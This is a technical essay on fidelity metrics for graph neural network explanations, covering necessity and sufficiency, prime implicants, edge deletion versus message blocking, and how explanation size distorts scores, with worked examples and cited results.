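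An explanation that names both motifs gets perfect scores under the rule "A or B", but a reader could then make the opposite mistake and think that the model needs both. The same subgraph gets exactly the same scores under "A and B". Strict necessity separates the two rules, because deleting A alone changes the output under "A and B" but not under "A or B". No subgraph is strictly faithful under "A or B". Naming one motif fails the necessity condition because the other is still there, and naming both fails because deleting just one has no effect.

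When the rule is "A and B" and the explainer names only A, both scores are 1. A is half of the reason, but it looks like the whole reason if judged by Fid+ alone and as useless as D if judged by Fid− alone.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* gives a similar example from real molecules. Deleting three edges breaks up a molecule's nitrobenzene structure (an NO₂ group on a benzene ring) and flips the prediction, but those three edges don't show everything that made the molecule look mutagenic. CF-GNNExplainer searches for small deletions of this kind, and its subgraphs rarely passed the keep-only test. When Tan and colleagues compared its subgraphs with the nitrobenzene reference, 66% of the edges it marked were in the reference, but it marked only 39% of the reference edges. GNNExplainer marked 85% of the reference edges, and 60% of the edges it marked were correct.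 So CF-GNNExplainer's poor keep-only score probably reflects incomplete explanations more than wrong ones.

Combining the two scores loses this distinction. Naming A alone gives a Fid_Δ and a characterization score of 0 under both "A or B" and "A and B". With separate scores, (0, 0) suggests that something else can produce the same prediction, while (1, 1) suggests that the explanation is missing something.

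Even the pair (0, 0) is ambiguous, because every subgraph gets it when the prediction depends on something being absent. Suppose the model predicts "not mutagenic" whenever a molecule has no NO₂ group. Deleting atoms and bonds can't create one, so the output stays the same whether the explanation is a carbon ring, a single atom or the whole molecule. A reader might wrongly conclude from the Fid− of 0 that the carbon ring makes the molecule harmless, or might remember the "A or B" case and look for a nonexistent second copy of the evidence. A model that gave the same answer for every molecule would also get (0, 0).

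Adding an NO₂ group would reveal which pattern the model responds to. But Azzolin, Longa and colleagues point out that once additions count as changes, a strictly faithful explanation may not exist, because someone can always add the pattern that indicates the other class. The basis for the prediction is clear enough, but a list of the parts that are present can't express it.

### Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

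Tan and colleagues took the names "probability of necessity" and "probability of sufficiency" from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, define them for a cause x and an effect y, along with a third quantity that combines them:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y) \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y') \qquad \mathrm{PNS} = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'})$$

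A prime marks absence, and a subscript marks an intervention that sets the cause. PN is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. PS is the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the effect, given that both were absent. PNS is the probability that the effect would occur with the cause but not without it.

The removal test resembles Pearl's probability of necessity (PN). It starts from graphs where the subgraph and the prediction are both present, removes the subgraph, and counts how often the prediction changes. One difference is that the "cause" varies, because each graph has its own subgraph. Tian and Pearl explain that PN emphasizes the absence of alternative processes that could account for the effect. Under "A or B", motif B is such an alternative, so A gets a Fid+ of 0.

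The keep-only test is quite different from Pearl's PS. To estimate PS, one would take graphs that have neither the subgraph nor the prediction, insert the subgraph, and leave everything else alone. The keep-only test instead starts from a graph that has the subgraph and deletes everything else.

*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of a fire that starts only if someone strikes a match and there is oxygen in the room, which is an "A and B" rule. If oxygen is present 99% of the time, someone strikes a match 1% of the time, and the two are independent, the PS of the match is 0.99, because a match struck in a room without a fire would nearly always find oxygen. The PS of oxygen is only 0.01. This fits the usual intuition that the match caused the fire. The keep-only test, in contrast, amounts to striking the match in a vacuum, so nothing burns and Fid− is 1, the worst possible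 value. Oxygen without a match gets the same Fid−, and Fid+ is 1 for both, so neither score separates the match from the oxygen.

A motif that triggers a prediction in almost any normal molecule could likewise have a high PS in Pearl's sense and still fail the keep-only test. But PS also depends on how often different backgrounds occur. Pearl describes a variant in which the match and the oxygen are always both present or both absent. Fire works just as before, but PS is 0 for both because any room without a struck match also has no oxygen. PS measures what a cause would do across a population of cases, whereas the keep-only test measures what one subgraph does with no surroundings.

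Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, use PNS as the target for an explainer. In general, PNS can't be calculated from the two separate probabilities, since they don't reveal how often both conditions hold in the same case. But there is a lower bound, which Cai and colleagues maximise instead:

$$\mathrm{PNS}(\xi) \;\ge\; \max\big\{0,\; P(Y_{\xi^c} \neq \hat{y}) + P(Y_{\xi} = \hat{y}) - 1\big\}$$

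Here ξ is the event that the graph is the explanation subgraph, $\xi^c$ is the event that it is something else, and Y is the model's prediction in each case. If the single removal test stands in for $\xi^c$, the two probabilities become Fid+ and 1 − Fid− in label form, and the bound is Fid_Δ, or 0 if Fid_Δ is negative. In label form, then, the share of graphs whose subgraph passes both tests is at least Fid_Δ.

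On the molecules of Tan and colleagues, for example, GNNExplainer scored 71.79% on the removal test and 97.44% on the keep-only test, so at least 69.23% of its subgraphs passed both. The share can't exceed the lower of the two scores, so it was between 69% and 72%. Gem scored 83.01% and 76.42%, so its share could have been from 59% to 76%. Each method's harmonic mean (82.67% for GNNExplainer and 79.58% for Gem) is above its range, so it shouldn't be read as the share of explanations that are both necessary and sufficient. With the results for each graph, that share can be counted directly.

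The bound is exact under monotonicity, an assumption that rules out cases where keeping only the subgraph loses the prediction but removing it preserves the prediction. The unrelated part D in the table is such a case, so the assumption fails precisely when an explanation is bad. Cai and colleagues also take "something else" to mean any graph that differs from the explanation, which is broader than its meaning in the removal test. They criticise CF², the explainer of Tan and colleagues, for sampling only one alternative.

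### Prime implicants

Logic has a stricter notion of a sufficient reason that doesn't involve probabilities. A *prime implicant* explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, whatever happens to the other features. For graphs, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues define it as a subgraph R of G with two properties:

1. The model makes the same prediction on every graph between R and G, meaning every graph that contains R and is contained in G.
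2. No smaller part of R has the first property.

"A or B" has two prime implicants, A and B. "A and B" has one, the two motifs together. In the graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, any two red nodes form a prime implicant, because two are enough to match all the blue ones. A single red node is not a prime implicant, even though its Fid− is perfect.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues show that when scores consider all possible deletions, an explanation has the highest possible sufficiency if and only if it contains a prime implicant of the graph. They also show that its necessity is above zero if and only if it overlaps with every prime implicant.

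The two basic scores are enough to check these conditions if restoring deleted parts of the graph can never undo the classifier's prediction. If such a classifier makes the prediction on the subgraph alone, it also makes it on every larger graph up to the original, so a Fid− of 0 in label form means that the explanation contains a prime implicant. If the prediction disappears after removing the explanation, the complement can't contain a prime implicant, so a Fid+ of 1 means that the explanation overlaps with all of them. "A or B" and "A and B" both behave this way. Comparing red and blue nodes doesn't, because restoring a blue node can flip the answer. This is why the single red node could get a perfect Fid− without being sufficient.

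In logic, an absence can be a prime implicant. *Prime Implicant Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction* (2025) gives an example with two prime implicants, "x and y" and "not z". A subgraph can't represent an absence like "not z", so for the molecule without an NO₂ group, the only prime implicant is the empty subgraph. This is technically correct, since no part of the molecule has to be there, but it doesn't help a chemist.

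Prime implicants are also hard to use. Checking one can require running the model on every graph between R and G, which is again 2²⁴ graphs for the 30-bond molecule. They can be large too. If a model checks that a graph has no isolated nodes, a prime implicant must include enough edges to touch every node, so its size grows with the number of nodes.

### Trivial explanations

It is much easier to look for the smallest subgraph on which the model makes the same prediction, without checking the graphs in between. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues call this subgraph a *trivial explanation* ("minimal explanation" in the version published at a 2025 conference). It gets a perfect Fid− in label form by definition, but it may reveal almost nothing about how the classifier makes predictions.

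The proof compares two classifiers. One checks whether a graph has at least one edge, and the other checks whether every node has an edge. The rules differ, since a graph with two connected nodes and one isolated node satisfies only the first. When both classifiers answer "yes", any single edge is a trivial explanation for both, because an edge with its two endpoints satisfies both rules, and when both answer "no", any single node is a trivial explanation for both. So the two classifiers have identical trivial explanations on every graph where they agree, and a user could collect thousands of these explanations without learning which rule the model follows.

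Fid+ doesn't always help. In a triangle, deleting one edge leaves two edges that still touch all three nodes, so both classifiers still output "yes". A single edge therefore gets (0, 0) for both. The prime implicants differ, though, because the first rule needs any one edge and the second needs any two.

In another of their examples, Fid+ does help. Nodes 1 and 2 share an edge, node 3 is isolated, and the second classifier outputs "no". A person would name node 3 as the reason. But node 1 is also a trivial explanation, because any node kept on its own is isolated, so both nodes have a Fid− of 0. If removal deletes the node itself, removing node 3 flips the output to "yes", while removing node 1 leaves two isolated nodes and the output stays "no". Node 3 therefore gets a Fid+ of 1 and node 1 gets 0, so using both scores singles out node 3.

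This matters because many methods look for small subgraphs that preserve the prediction. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that several popular self-explaining GNNs achieve their training objective exactly when they output trivial explanations, assuming the model is always accurate and its explanation fully includes or fully excludes each edge. They expect a similar result for many post-hoc explainers, including GNNExplainer.

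If the rule is that a certain motif must appear somewhere in the graph, a trivial explanation for a positive answer is also a prime implicant, because adding more of the graph can't make the motif disappear. Many benchmarks have labels of this kind. An explainer can do well on all of them and still give uninformative explanations when the model counts, compares, or checks that something holds throughout the graph.

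### When only the whole graph is strictly faithful

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that designing explainers to aim for strict faithfulness in response to these problems would be pointless for an important class of GNNs. These are *injective* GNNs, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Injectivity lets a GNN distinguish as many graphs as possible, and it is why a GIN uses sums.

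The theorem covers two-class classification and changes that delete or alter parts of the graph without adding any. If an injective GNN classifies whole graphs, the only strictly faithful explanation is the entire graph. If an injective GNN with L layers classifies nodes by passing messages between neighbours, the only strictly faithful explanation is the target node's entire L-hop neighbourhood (everything within L edges of the node).

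A two-layer GNN that classifies node a in the chain a–b–c–d illustrates the proof. Information from b and c reaches a within two layers, but information from d doesn't. If an explanation leaves out c, changing c's features changes the complement, and because the model is injective, the output must move at least slightly. The explanation is therefore not strictly sufficient. An explanation that includes everything within two edges of a is strictly sufficient, since nothing outside it can affect the output, and any change inside it does affect the output. For a whole-graph prediction, the same argument shows that nothing can be left out, because every node contributes to the output.

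A strictly faithful explanation depends on the number of layers and the shape of the graph, but not on anything the model learned. Two models with the same number of layers would have the same explanations even if they were trained on opposite labels.

The theorem relies on counting any movement in the output as a change, even from 0.9000 to 0.8999. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues note that it doesn't hold if only the predicted label counts, because a small shift in confidence usually doesn't change the label. This is why "A and B" could have a strictly faithful explanation smaller than the whole graph. The theorem also doesn't cover GNNs that aren't injective, such as those that average over neighbours. In self-explaining GNNs, a smaller subgraph can be strictly faithful in principle, but Azzolin, Longa and colleagues found that popular designs don't meet the conditions for it.

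They also suggest responding to their result by giving up strict faithfulness and looking for explanations that are faithful enough and smaller than the whole graph. I think this is right, in the sense that a chemist would learn something from hearing that 6 of a molecule's 30 bonds keep the probability within 0.05 of its original value, whichever of the other bonds are missing. However, a differently trained model might need a different set of six bonds.

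 The tolerance of 0.05 and the set of deletions behind it then become part of the explanation, and a reader needs to know both.

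## What "removing" a part does to the model's computation

"Deleting" part of a graph can mean any of several changes to the model's computation. The formulas for Fid+ and Fid− don't specify which change to make, and different programs implement different ones.

### Removal operations in use

Take the chain a–b–c with features 1, 2 and 4 again. With two layers that add each node's value to its neighbours' values, a ends up at 10. If an explainer marks b as the reason for this value, someone who wants to test the explanation could remove b in any of these ways:

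| Operation | Value of a after two layers |
|---|---|
| No removal | 10 |
| Delete node b and its edges | 1 |
| Delete the edge a–b | 1 |
| Block the messages between a and b in both layers | 1 |
| Block those messages in the second layer only | 3 |
| Set b's feature to 0 | 6 |
| Replace b's feature with a 5 from another graph | 16 |

Node b stays in the chain when its feature is set to 0. It still collects 1 from a and 4 from c in the first layer and passes the total to a in the second, so information from c still reaches a through the "removed" node. Replacing the feature with a larger value from another graph adds new evidence, and here it raises a's value instead of lowering it. Deleting node b and deleting only the edge a–b give the same value at a, but the sum over all nodes falls from 39 to 5 when the node is deleted and to 25 when only the edge is.

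Setting an edge's weight to zero can amount to deleting the edge or to blocking its message, depending on where the layer applies the weight, so it is harder to place in the table.

Researchers have used all of these operations. The unfaithfulness score of Agarwal and colleagues sets the features outside the explanation to zero. While searching for an explanation, SubgraphX similarly keeps every edge and zeroes the features of the absent nodes. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) justifies this choice on the grounds that graphs are very sensitive to changes in structure. In Dive into Graphs' *Source code for dig.xgraph.method.subgraphx*, zero-filling is only the default way to build a subgraph.

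Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, had a related worry about deleting edges. A GNN trained on graphs where every node has many neighbours may become unstable on a graph where some nodes have few. An edge can then matter for normalisation alone, even though the model has no use for the message it carries. Their explainer, GraphMask, therefore leaves the edge in place and replaces its message m with a learned baseline b:

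$$\tilde{m} = z\,m + (1 - z)\,b$$

Here z is 1 if GraphMask keeps the message and 0 if GraphMask replaces it. GraphMask makes this choice separately in each layer, so it can reveal differences between layers. Deleting an edge from the input can't, because it removes the edge from every layer at once. In a three-layer question-answering model, for example, 73.5% of the edges were of a type called COMPLEMENT, and GraphMask kept some of their messages in the first layer but none in the other two.

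Nerini and colleagues remove edges and features differently in the same benchmark. They score an explanation's edges by deleting edges one at a time, most important first, and counting the deletions needed to flip the prediction, up to a limit of 100. They score its features by replacing values with those from a reference graph that the model puts in a different class. The two counts aren't really comparable, because replacing a feature can add evidence for the other class as well as remove evidence for the original one.

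Some scores delete only a random part of the graph. *GInX-Eval* distinguishes hard from soft edge removal. Researchers who study circuits in language models must similarly choose what to substitute for an internal value.

### A divergence and a distribution over changed graphs

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues fit the common scores into one template. Someone who defines a score chooses a distribution over changed graphs and a divergence d, which measures how far the model's output moves:

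$$\mathrm{Suf}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_S}\big[d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)\big] \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)\big]$$

Graphs drawn from $p_S$ keep the explanation subgraph S and change its complement, while those drawn from $p_C$ keep the complement and change S. A sufficient explanation has a low raw Suf, and a necessary one has a high raw Nec. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues usually report exp(−Suf) and 1 − exp(−Nec), so that higher is better for both.

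For Fid−, the distribution $p_S$ contains a single graph, in which every edge outside S is deleted and every feature outside S is set to zero. The divergence is the change in the predicted class's probability. The unfaithfulness score also uses a single graph, but this one has zeroed features and keeps all its edges, and the divergence is the KL divergence. In their reading, the probability of sufficiency multiplies each element outside the explanation by its relevance score instead of removing it.

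Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that changing only the distribution can move a score across the whole range of d. They start with an explanation whose sufficiency score is perfect because no graph in the distribution changes the output. If some other graph contains the explanation but gets a completely different output, a distribution that puts all its weight on that graph makes the score as bad as possible. In the earlier example with three red nodes and two blue ones, an explanation that names one red node gets the best possible score (in label form) if the test deletes everything else, but the worst if it deletes only the other two red nodes.

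The theorem covers any distribution, including ones that nobody would pick in good faith. But the distributions behind scores used in practice also often have little or no overlap, because zeroing features and deleting edges rarely produce the same graph. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues warn that a bank required to certify its explanations could pick whichever distribution makes them look most faithful, and they argue that it should have to disclose its choice.

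To see how much this matters, they scored the explanations of three self-explaining GNNs (LECI, GSAT and CIGA) on Motif2, a synthetic dataset in which one of three motifs sets the label. They compared two distributions of changed graphs. The first replaces the complement with another graph's complement, joined to the explanation by random edges, and also includes random deletions. The second only deletes random edges from the complement. They drew eight changed graphs per explanation and averaged over five training seeds. The table gives sufficiency as a percentage, where higher is better.

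| Test graphs | Model | Swap complements and delete edges | Delete edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of base as in training | LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| Same kinds of base as in training | GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 |
| Same kinds of base as in training | CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 |
| New kind of base | LECI | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| New kind of base | GSAT | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| New kind of base | CIGA | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

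On familiar bases, LECI ranks above GSAT if the test swaps complements and below it if the test only deletes edges. On new bases, the order of CIGA and LECI also depends on the operation. These reversals are weak evidence that the operation affects rankings, since the leads are about as large as the variation between seeds, and the rankings on two other datasets didn't change with the operation. The effect on the scores themselves is more consistent. All 18 scores across the three datasets are higher when the test only deletes edges, and one of CIGA's rises from 55 to 70. Interpreting a sufficiency score therefore requires knowing which operation the test used.

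### Deleting an edge or blocking its message

Removing even a single edge is ambiguous. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) compare deleting an edge with blocking its message. When an edge is deleted, the model recomputes everything that depends on the set of edges, including degrees and attention weights. Blocking the message keeps the edge in the graph but replaces its message with zero, leaving every other weight unchanged.

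Their example is a node with three neighbours in a layer that weights each message by one over the number of neighbours. Suppose the messages are 3, 6 and 9, so the node receives their average, 6, and an explanation marks the edges that carry the 3 and the 6. Deleting those edges leaves one neighbour, whose message now has a weight of 1, so the node receives 9, which is 3 more than before. Blocking the messages on those edges instead leaves the remaining message with its weight of 1/3, so the node receives 3, which is 3 less than before.

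Common layers behave in the same way. In the chain a–b–c, removing what b receives from a has these effects on b's value after one layer, with the same weights as in the earlier examples:

| Layer | Original | Edge a–b deleted | Message from a blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| GCN | 2.71 | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| GAT | 3.10 | 3.33 | 3.00 |

In the GCN and the GAT, deleting the edge raises b's value because node a has the smallest feature, and without it the larger features of b and c get more weight.

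Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and blocking give the same output if every layer meets two conditions and the final prediction depends only on the node values. First, adding a zero message must never change the aggregate. A sum meets this, but a mean doesn't, because the zero still counts in the denominator. Second, the weight on a message must not depend on which other edges exist. A GIN meets both conditions. A GCN fails the second because its weights depend on node degrees, and a GAT fails it because its attention weights depend on a node's other edges.

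If the layer sums its messages, the difference between the two results at node v in the first layer is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{surviving}} \big(c'_{uv} - c_{uv}\big)\, m_{uv}$$

where $m_{uv}$ is the message from u, $c_{uv}$ is its original weight and $c'_{uv}$ is its weight after deletion. In the example with three neighbours, this is (1 − 1/3) × 9 = 6, the gap between 9 and 3. The gap comes entirely from messages that nobody tried to remove. A larger change in the weights doesn't always produce a larger gap, though, because the changes can cancel. If two surviving messages of 1 and −1 each gain 2 in weight, the gap is zero.

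To check that the conditions matter, Di Mauro and colleagues tried every set of removals on a small irregular graph, using untrained models. They compared the logits, the raw class scores that a model converts into probabilities, under the two operations. The largest gap was 0.605 for a GCN and 0.715 for GATv2, a later version of the GAT. GraphSAGE, another common GNN, had a gap of 0.410 when it took the mean of its messages and no gap when it summed them with the same weights. The GIN also had no gap. These worst cases on random weights show that the two operations can give different logits, but not how much the logits differ in a trained model.

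By default, PyTorch Geometric removes an edge by blocking its messages. *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* runs the model with the explanation's mask for Fid− and with one minus the mask for Fid+. *explainer.py* multiplies the node features by the mask but passes the list of edges to the model unchanged. *utils.py* sets the same edge mask on every layer, and *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* multiplies each finished message by its mask value just before aggregation, after a GCN has already applied its degree weights.

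For a GCN, this Fid+ can therefore differ from the one a researcher gets by deleting the edges, even though both use the same formula. If the explanation is still a soft mask, an edge with a mask value of 0.4 sends 40% of its message in the keep-only run and 60% in the removal run, so neither run tests a definite subgraph.

A blocked edge still counts towards node degrees in a GCN. A model that has learned to count edges, a shortcut that works on BA-2Motifs, may therefore still use some of the evidence that the test was supposed to remove.

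### Scoring explainers under both operations

Many explainers also alter the graph or its messages while searching for an explanation, so the choice between deletion and blocking arises in both the search and the scoring. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether the two choices interact.

One method applies Integrated Gradients to a gate on each edge that opens gradually from 0 to 1. The gradients accumulated along the way give each edge a score, and the scores sum to the total change in the output. In one version, the gate acts before the model computes degrees or attention, which corresponds to deleting the edge. In the other, it acts on the finished message, which corresponds to blocking the message.

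Each version produces a ranking of the edges. Di Mauro and colleagues removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of each ranking, once by deletion and once by blocking, and recorded how far the predicted class's logit fell. The score F is the area under that curve, so a larger F means a larger effect. With the operation used to build the ranking written before the one used to score it, the comparisons are

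$$C_{\mathrm{del}} = F_{\mathrm{del,\,del}} - F_{\mathrm{block,\,del}} \qquad C_{\mathrm{block}} = F_{\mathrm{block,\,block}} - F_{\mathrm{del,\,block}}$$

Both numbers are positive if each ranking does better under its own operation. Their sum, D, is nonzero if the gap between the two rankings depends on the operation used for scoring. D can be positive even when one ranking is better under both operations. For example, if the numbers are 2 and −1, D is 1.

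Di Mauro and colleagues tested GIN and GCN models on nine datasets for classifying whole graphs, and GATv2 models on four of them. For each combination of dataset and model type, they trained 40 models, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. The GINs served as a control because the theory predicts that deletion and blocking give the same result on them, and the logits did agree to within 0.00001. The analysis left out Tox21, where the models were barely better than guessing. That left 11 combinations where deletion and blocking could give different results.

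The table also includes a second experiment that repeats the comparison with two versions of GNNExplainer. MUTAG and Mutagenicity are separate collections of molecules here.

| Dataset | Model | Integrated Gradients: C_del | Integrated Gradients: C_block | GNNExplainer: C_del | GNNExplainer: C_block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | 1.380 | −0.319 |
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | −0.141 | −0.705 |
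| SPMotif | GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.083 | −0.259 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| BACE | GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.230 | −0.021 |
| Reddit-Binary | GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 0.093 | −0.045 |
| MUTAG | GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.030 |
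| BACE | GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.036 |

For Integrated Gradients, the scoring operation changed how the two rankings compared in 10 of the 11 combinations. In nine of those, each ranking did better under the operation that built it. In the tenth, Synth-Dist, the ranking built by blocking was better under both operations. The eleventh, BA-2Motifs, showed no clear interaction. Its average D was −0.263 (95% interval −0.561 to 0.064), but D was positive for models with two layers and negative for deeper ones.

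The differences are sizable. On Mutagenicity with a GCN, the ranking built by deletion leads by 0.892 when the test deletes edges, which is an average lead of about 1.8 on the logit over the range from 0 to 50% removal. When the test blocks messages instead, the same ranking trails by 0.222.

The results for GNNExplainer are weaker. Each version did better under its own operation in only four of the 11 combinations, and on BA-MultiShapes each did *worse* under its own. One possible reason is that GNNExplainer's search resembles the keep-only test, whereas this test removes the edges that the search chose. GNNExplainer's rankings also often differed between restarts on the same graph, and a pilot with up to 1,600 optimisation steps (the main runs used 100) didn't fix this. Di Mauro and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

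They also scored each ranking from PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer under both operations. The logit score differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations. Blocking had the larger effect in five of those and deletion in two, so no simple correction would convert one score into the other.

### An advantage that comes from matching the score

In the Integrated Gradients experiment, the two rankings come from the same method, trained models and graphs, and differ only in where the gate sits. On Mutagenicity, one ranking would score higher if a benchmark used only deletion, and the other would score higher if it used only blocking. Neither result would show that one ranking describes the model better, because an explainer that uses the same removal operation as the score has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

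This can happen unintentionally. PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer multiplies finished messages by its mask, and the library's fidelity function does the same, so a user who relies on the defaults tests GNNExplainer with the operation it already uses. SubgraphX could get similar help from a score that sets features to zero, although Di Mauro and colleagues didn't test that combination. The results for GNNExplainer were mixed, so a match doesn't guarantee an advantage in any particular comparison. But if two explainers use different operations and one leads by a small margin under a single score, a match between its operation and the score's could plausibly explain the lead.

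The obvious remedy is to score every explainer under both operations. If the ranking stays the same, a match between an explainer and the scoring operation can't explain it. Otherwise, we have to decide which operation fits the question before we can say which explainer is better.

### Which output to read, and what counts as one edge

The comparison also depends on which output the score reads. Di Mauro and colleagues used three. The logit is the raw score of the predicted class. The margin compares this logit with those of the other classes:

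$$\text{margin} = z_c - \ln \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of the predicted class $c$. With two classes, the margin is the difference between the two logits. The third output is the probability.

Suppose removing a subgraph changes the two logits from (4, 1) to (2, −1). The predicted class's logit falls by 2, but the margin stays at 3 and the probability at 0.95, so only the logit shows an effect. When a model is very confident, the probability may also barely change even if the logits change a lot. If the logits go from (10, 0) to (6, 0), the predicted class's logit and the margin both fall by 4, while the probability falls by only about 0.002.

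The main result held across all three outputs. The interaction D was clearly positive in 10 of the 11 combinations on the logit, 9 on the margin and 10 on the probability. SPMotif had a clear interaction on the logit but not on the margin or the probability, while BA-2Motifs gained one on the probability.

A comparison of GNNExplainer and SubgraphX on Mutagenicity shows how this can affect a verdict about explainers. With explanations of the same size, deleting GNNExplainer's edges flipped the GCN's prediction 7.24 percentage points more often than deleting SubgraphX's. It also lowered the predicted class's probability slightly more. The two explainers did not differ clearly on the logit or the margin.

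It also matters whether a test removes an edge in one direction or both. Message passing treats an undirected edge as two arcs, one in each direction, and an explainer can score them separately. If only the arc from a to b is removed, b no longer receives messages from a, but a still receives messages from b. In a molecule, this amounts to removing half a bond, which has no chemical meaning. When Di Mauro and colleagues added the scores of the two arcs and removed them together, each Integrated Gradients ranking did better under its own operation in all 11 combinations, compared with nine for separate arcs. On BA-2Motifs, D went from an unclear −0.263 to 0.332.

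### How far the evidence goes

The experiment covers only whole-graph classification, and all three GATv2 combinations use molecular datasets, so the effects of attention can't be separated from those of molecular data. Di Mauro and colleagues also changed their plans, expanding the set of datasets and choosing the logit as the main output after discarding an earlier run but before looking at the final comparison. They acknowledge that this isn't a clean preregistration. The crossed design measures only the effect of removing top-ranked edges. Keep-only tests usually remove far more of the graph, so they may disturb degrees and attention more, but the experiment doesn't test this.

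Di Mauro and colleagues don't recommend one operation over the other. Deletion can create graphs unlike any in the training data, including chemically implausible molecules, and blocking can put the model into internal states that never occurred in training. A large effect under either operation shows that the output is sensitive to that change, but not that the explanation has found the true reason for the prediction.

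The question being asked sometimes determines which operation to use. To find out what a model would predict about a person if two of their friendships didn't exist, a researcher should delete the edges, so that the prediction also reflects the person having fewer friends. To test whether the model uses information passed through those friendships, the researcher should block the messages and leave the number of friends unchanged. When the question doesn't determine the operation, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend running both and reporting the operation, output, target class and unit of removal along with the score.

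## How the size of the explanation distorts the scores

An explanation that includes the whole graph gets the best possible Fid−, since keeping only the explanation changes nothing. It usually gets a high Fid+ too, because removing it leaves an empty graph, or unconnected nodes if the operation deletes only edges.

The molecule from the earlier example has a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. Suppose the model gives an empty graph a probability of 0.20. In the table, C is the characterization score.

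| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | Fid_Δ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO₂ group | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Whole molecule | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

An explanation that names the whole molecule gets the best result on every score, although a chemist learns nothing from it, except that its Fid+ would be low for a molecule that the model puts in the same class as an empty graph. If half of a dataset's predictions fall in that class, naming the whole graph every time gives an average label-form Fid+ of 0.5 and a C of 0.67.

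Trained models can come close to this extreme. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a self-explaining GNN, called GAT after its attention scores, that gives each edge a score between 0 and 1 and has no penalty on the total. When extra training rewarded it for giving the same explanation on a second pass, its average edge score on Mutagenicity reached 99.99%, and its Fid− was 0.00%. Adding a size penalty to this training cut the average edge score to 9.55% but raised Fid− to 0.61%, so the version that marks practically every edge does better on Fid− alone.

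A score therefore means little without the size of the subgraph. Many papers report size as sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|S|}{|G|}$$

Sparsity is the share of edges an explanation leaves out, so an explanation with 6 of a molecule's 30 bonds has a sparsity of 0.8. Tai and colleagues use the word for the average edge score, which is closer to the share kept, so a low sparsity is good in their tables.

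### Equal sizes, curves and averages

The simplest remedy is to give every explainer the same sparsity, as Yuan and colleagues did when they left out 70% of each BA-2Motifs graph. No explainer can then score higher by keeping more of the graph. But the true reason may not take up the same share of every graph. A six-bond reason makes up 20% of a 30-bond molecule and 10% of a 60-bond one. At a sparsity of 0.8, even a perfect explainer must include six irrelevant bonds in the larger molecule, and at 0.9 it must leave out half of the reason in the smaller one.

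The chosen level can also decide which explainer wins. Here are invented Fid− values for two explainers, where lower is better:

| Share of edges kept | Explainer X | Explainer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.00 |

X finds most of the evidence immediately but never finds the rest, while Y finds little at first but has all of it by an explanation size of 40%. Their curves cross between 20% and 30%, so X scores better at 20% and Y at 30%. Plotting both curves shows this, and a user who needs a very short explanation can choose X.

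Papers that compare many explainers usually reduce each curve to an average or an area, which hides the crossing. X has the better average over all five levels (0.17 against 0.20), but Y does if the 10% level is left out (0.10 against 0.16). The ranking by area under the curve also depends on the range. X is slightly better from 10% to 50% (0.068 against 0.070), and Y is clearly better from 20% to 50% (0.025 against 0.048). Neither range is more correct than the other, so a ranking based only on the average depends on how much weight the chosen range gives to short explanations.

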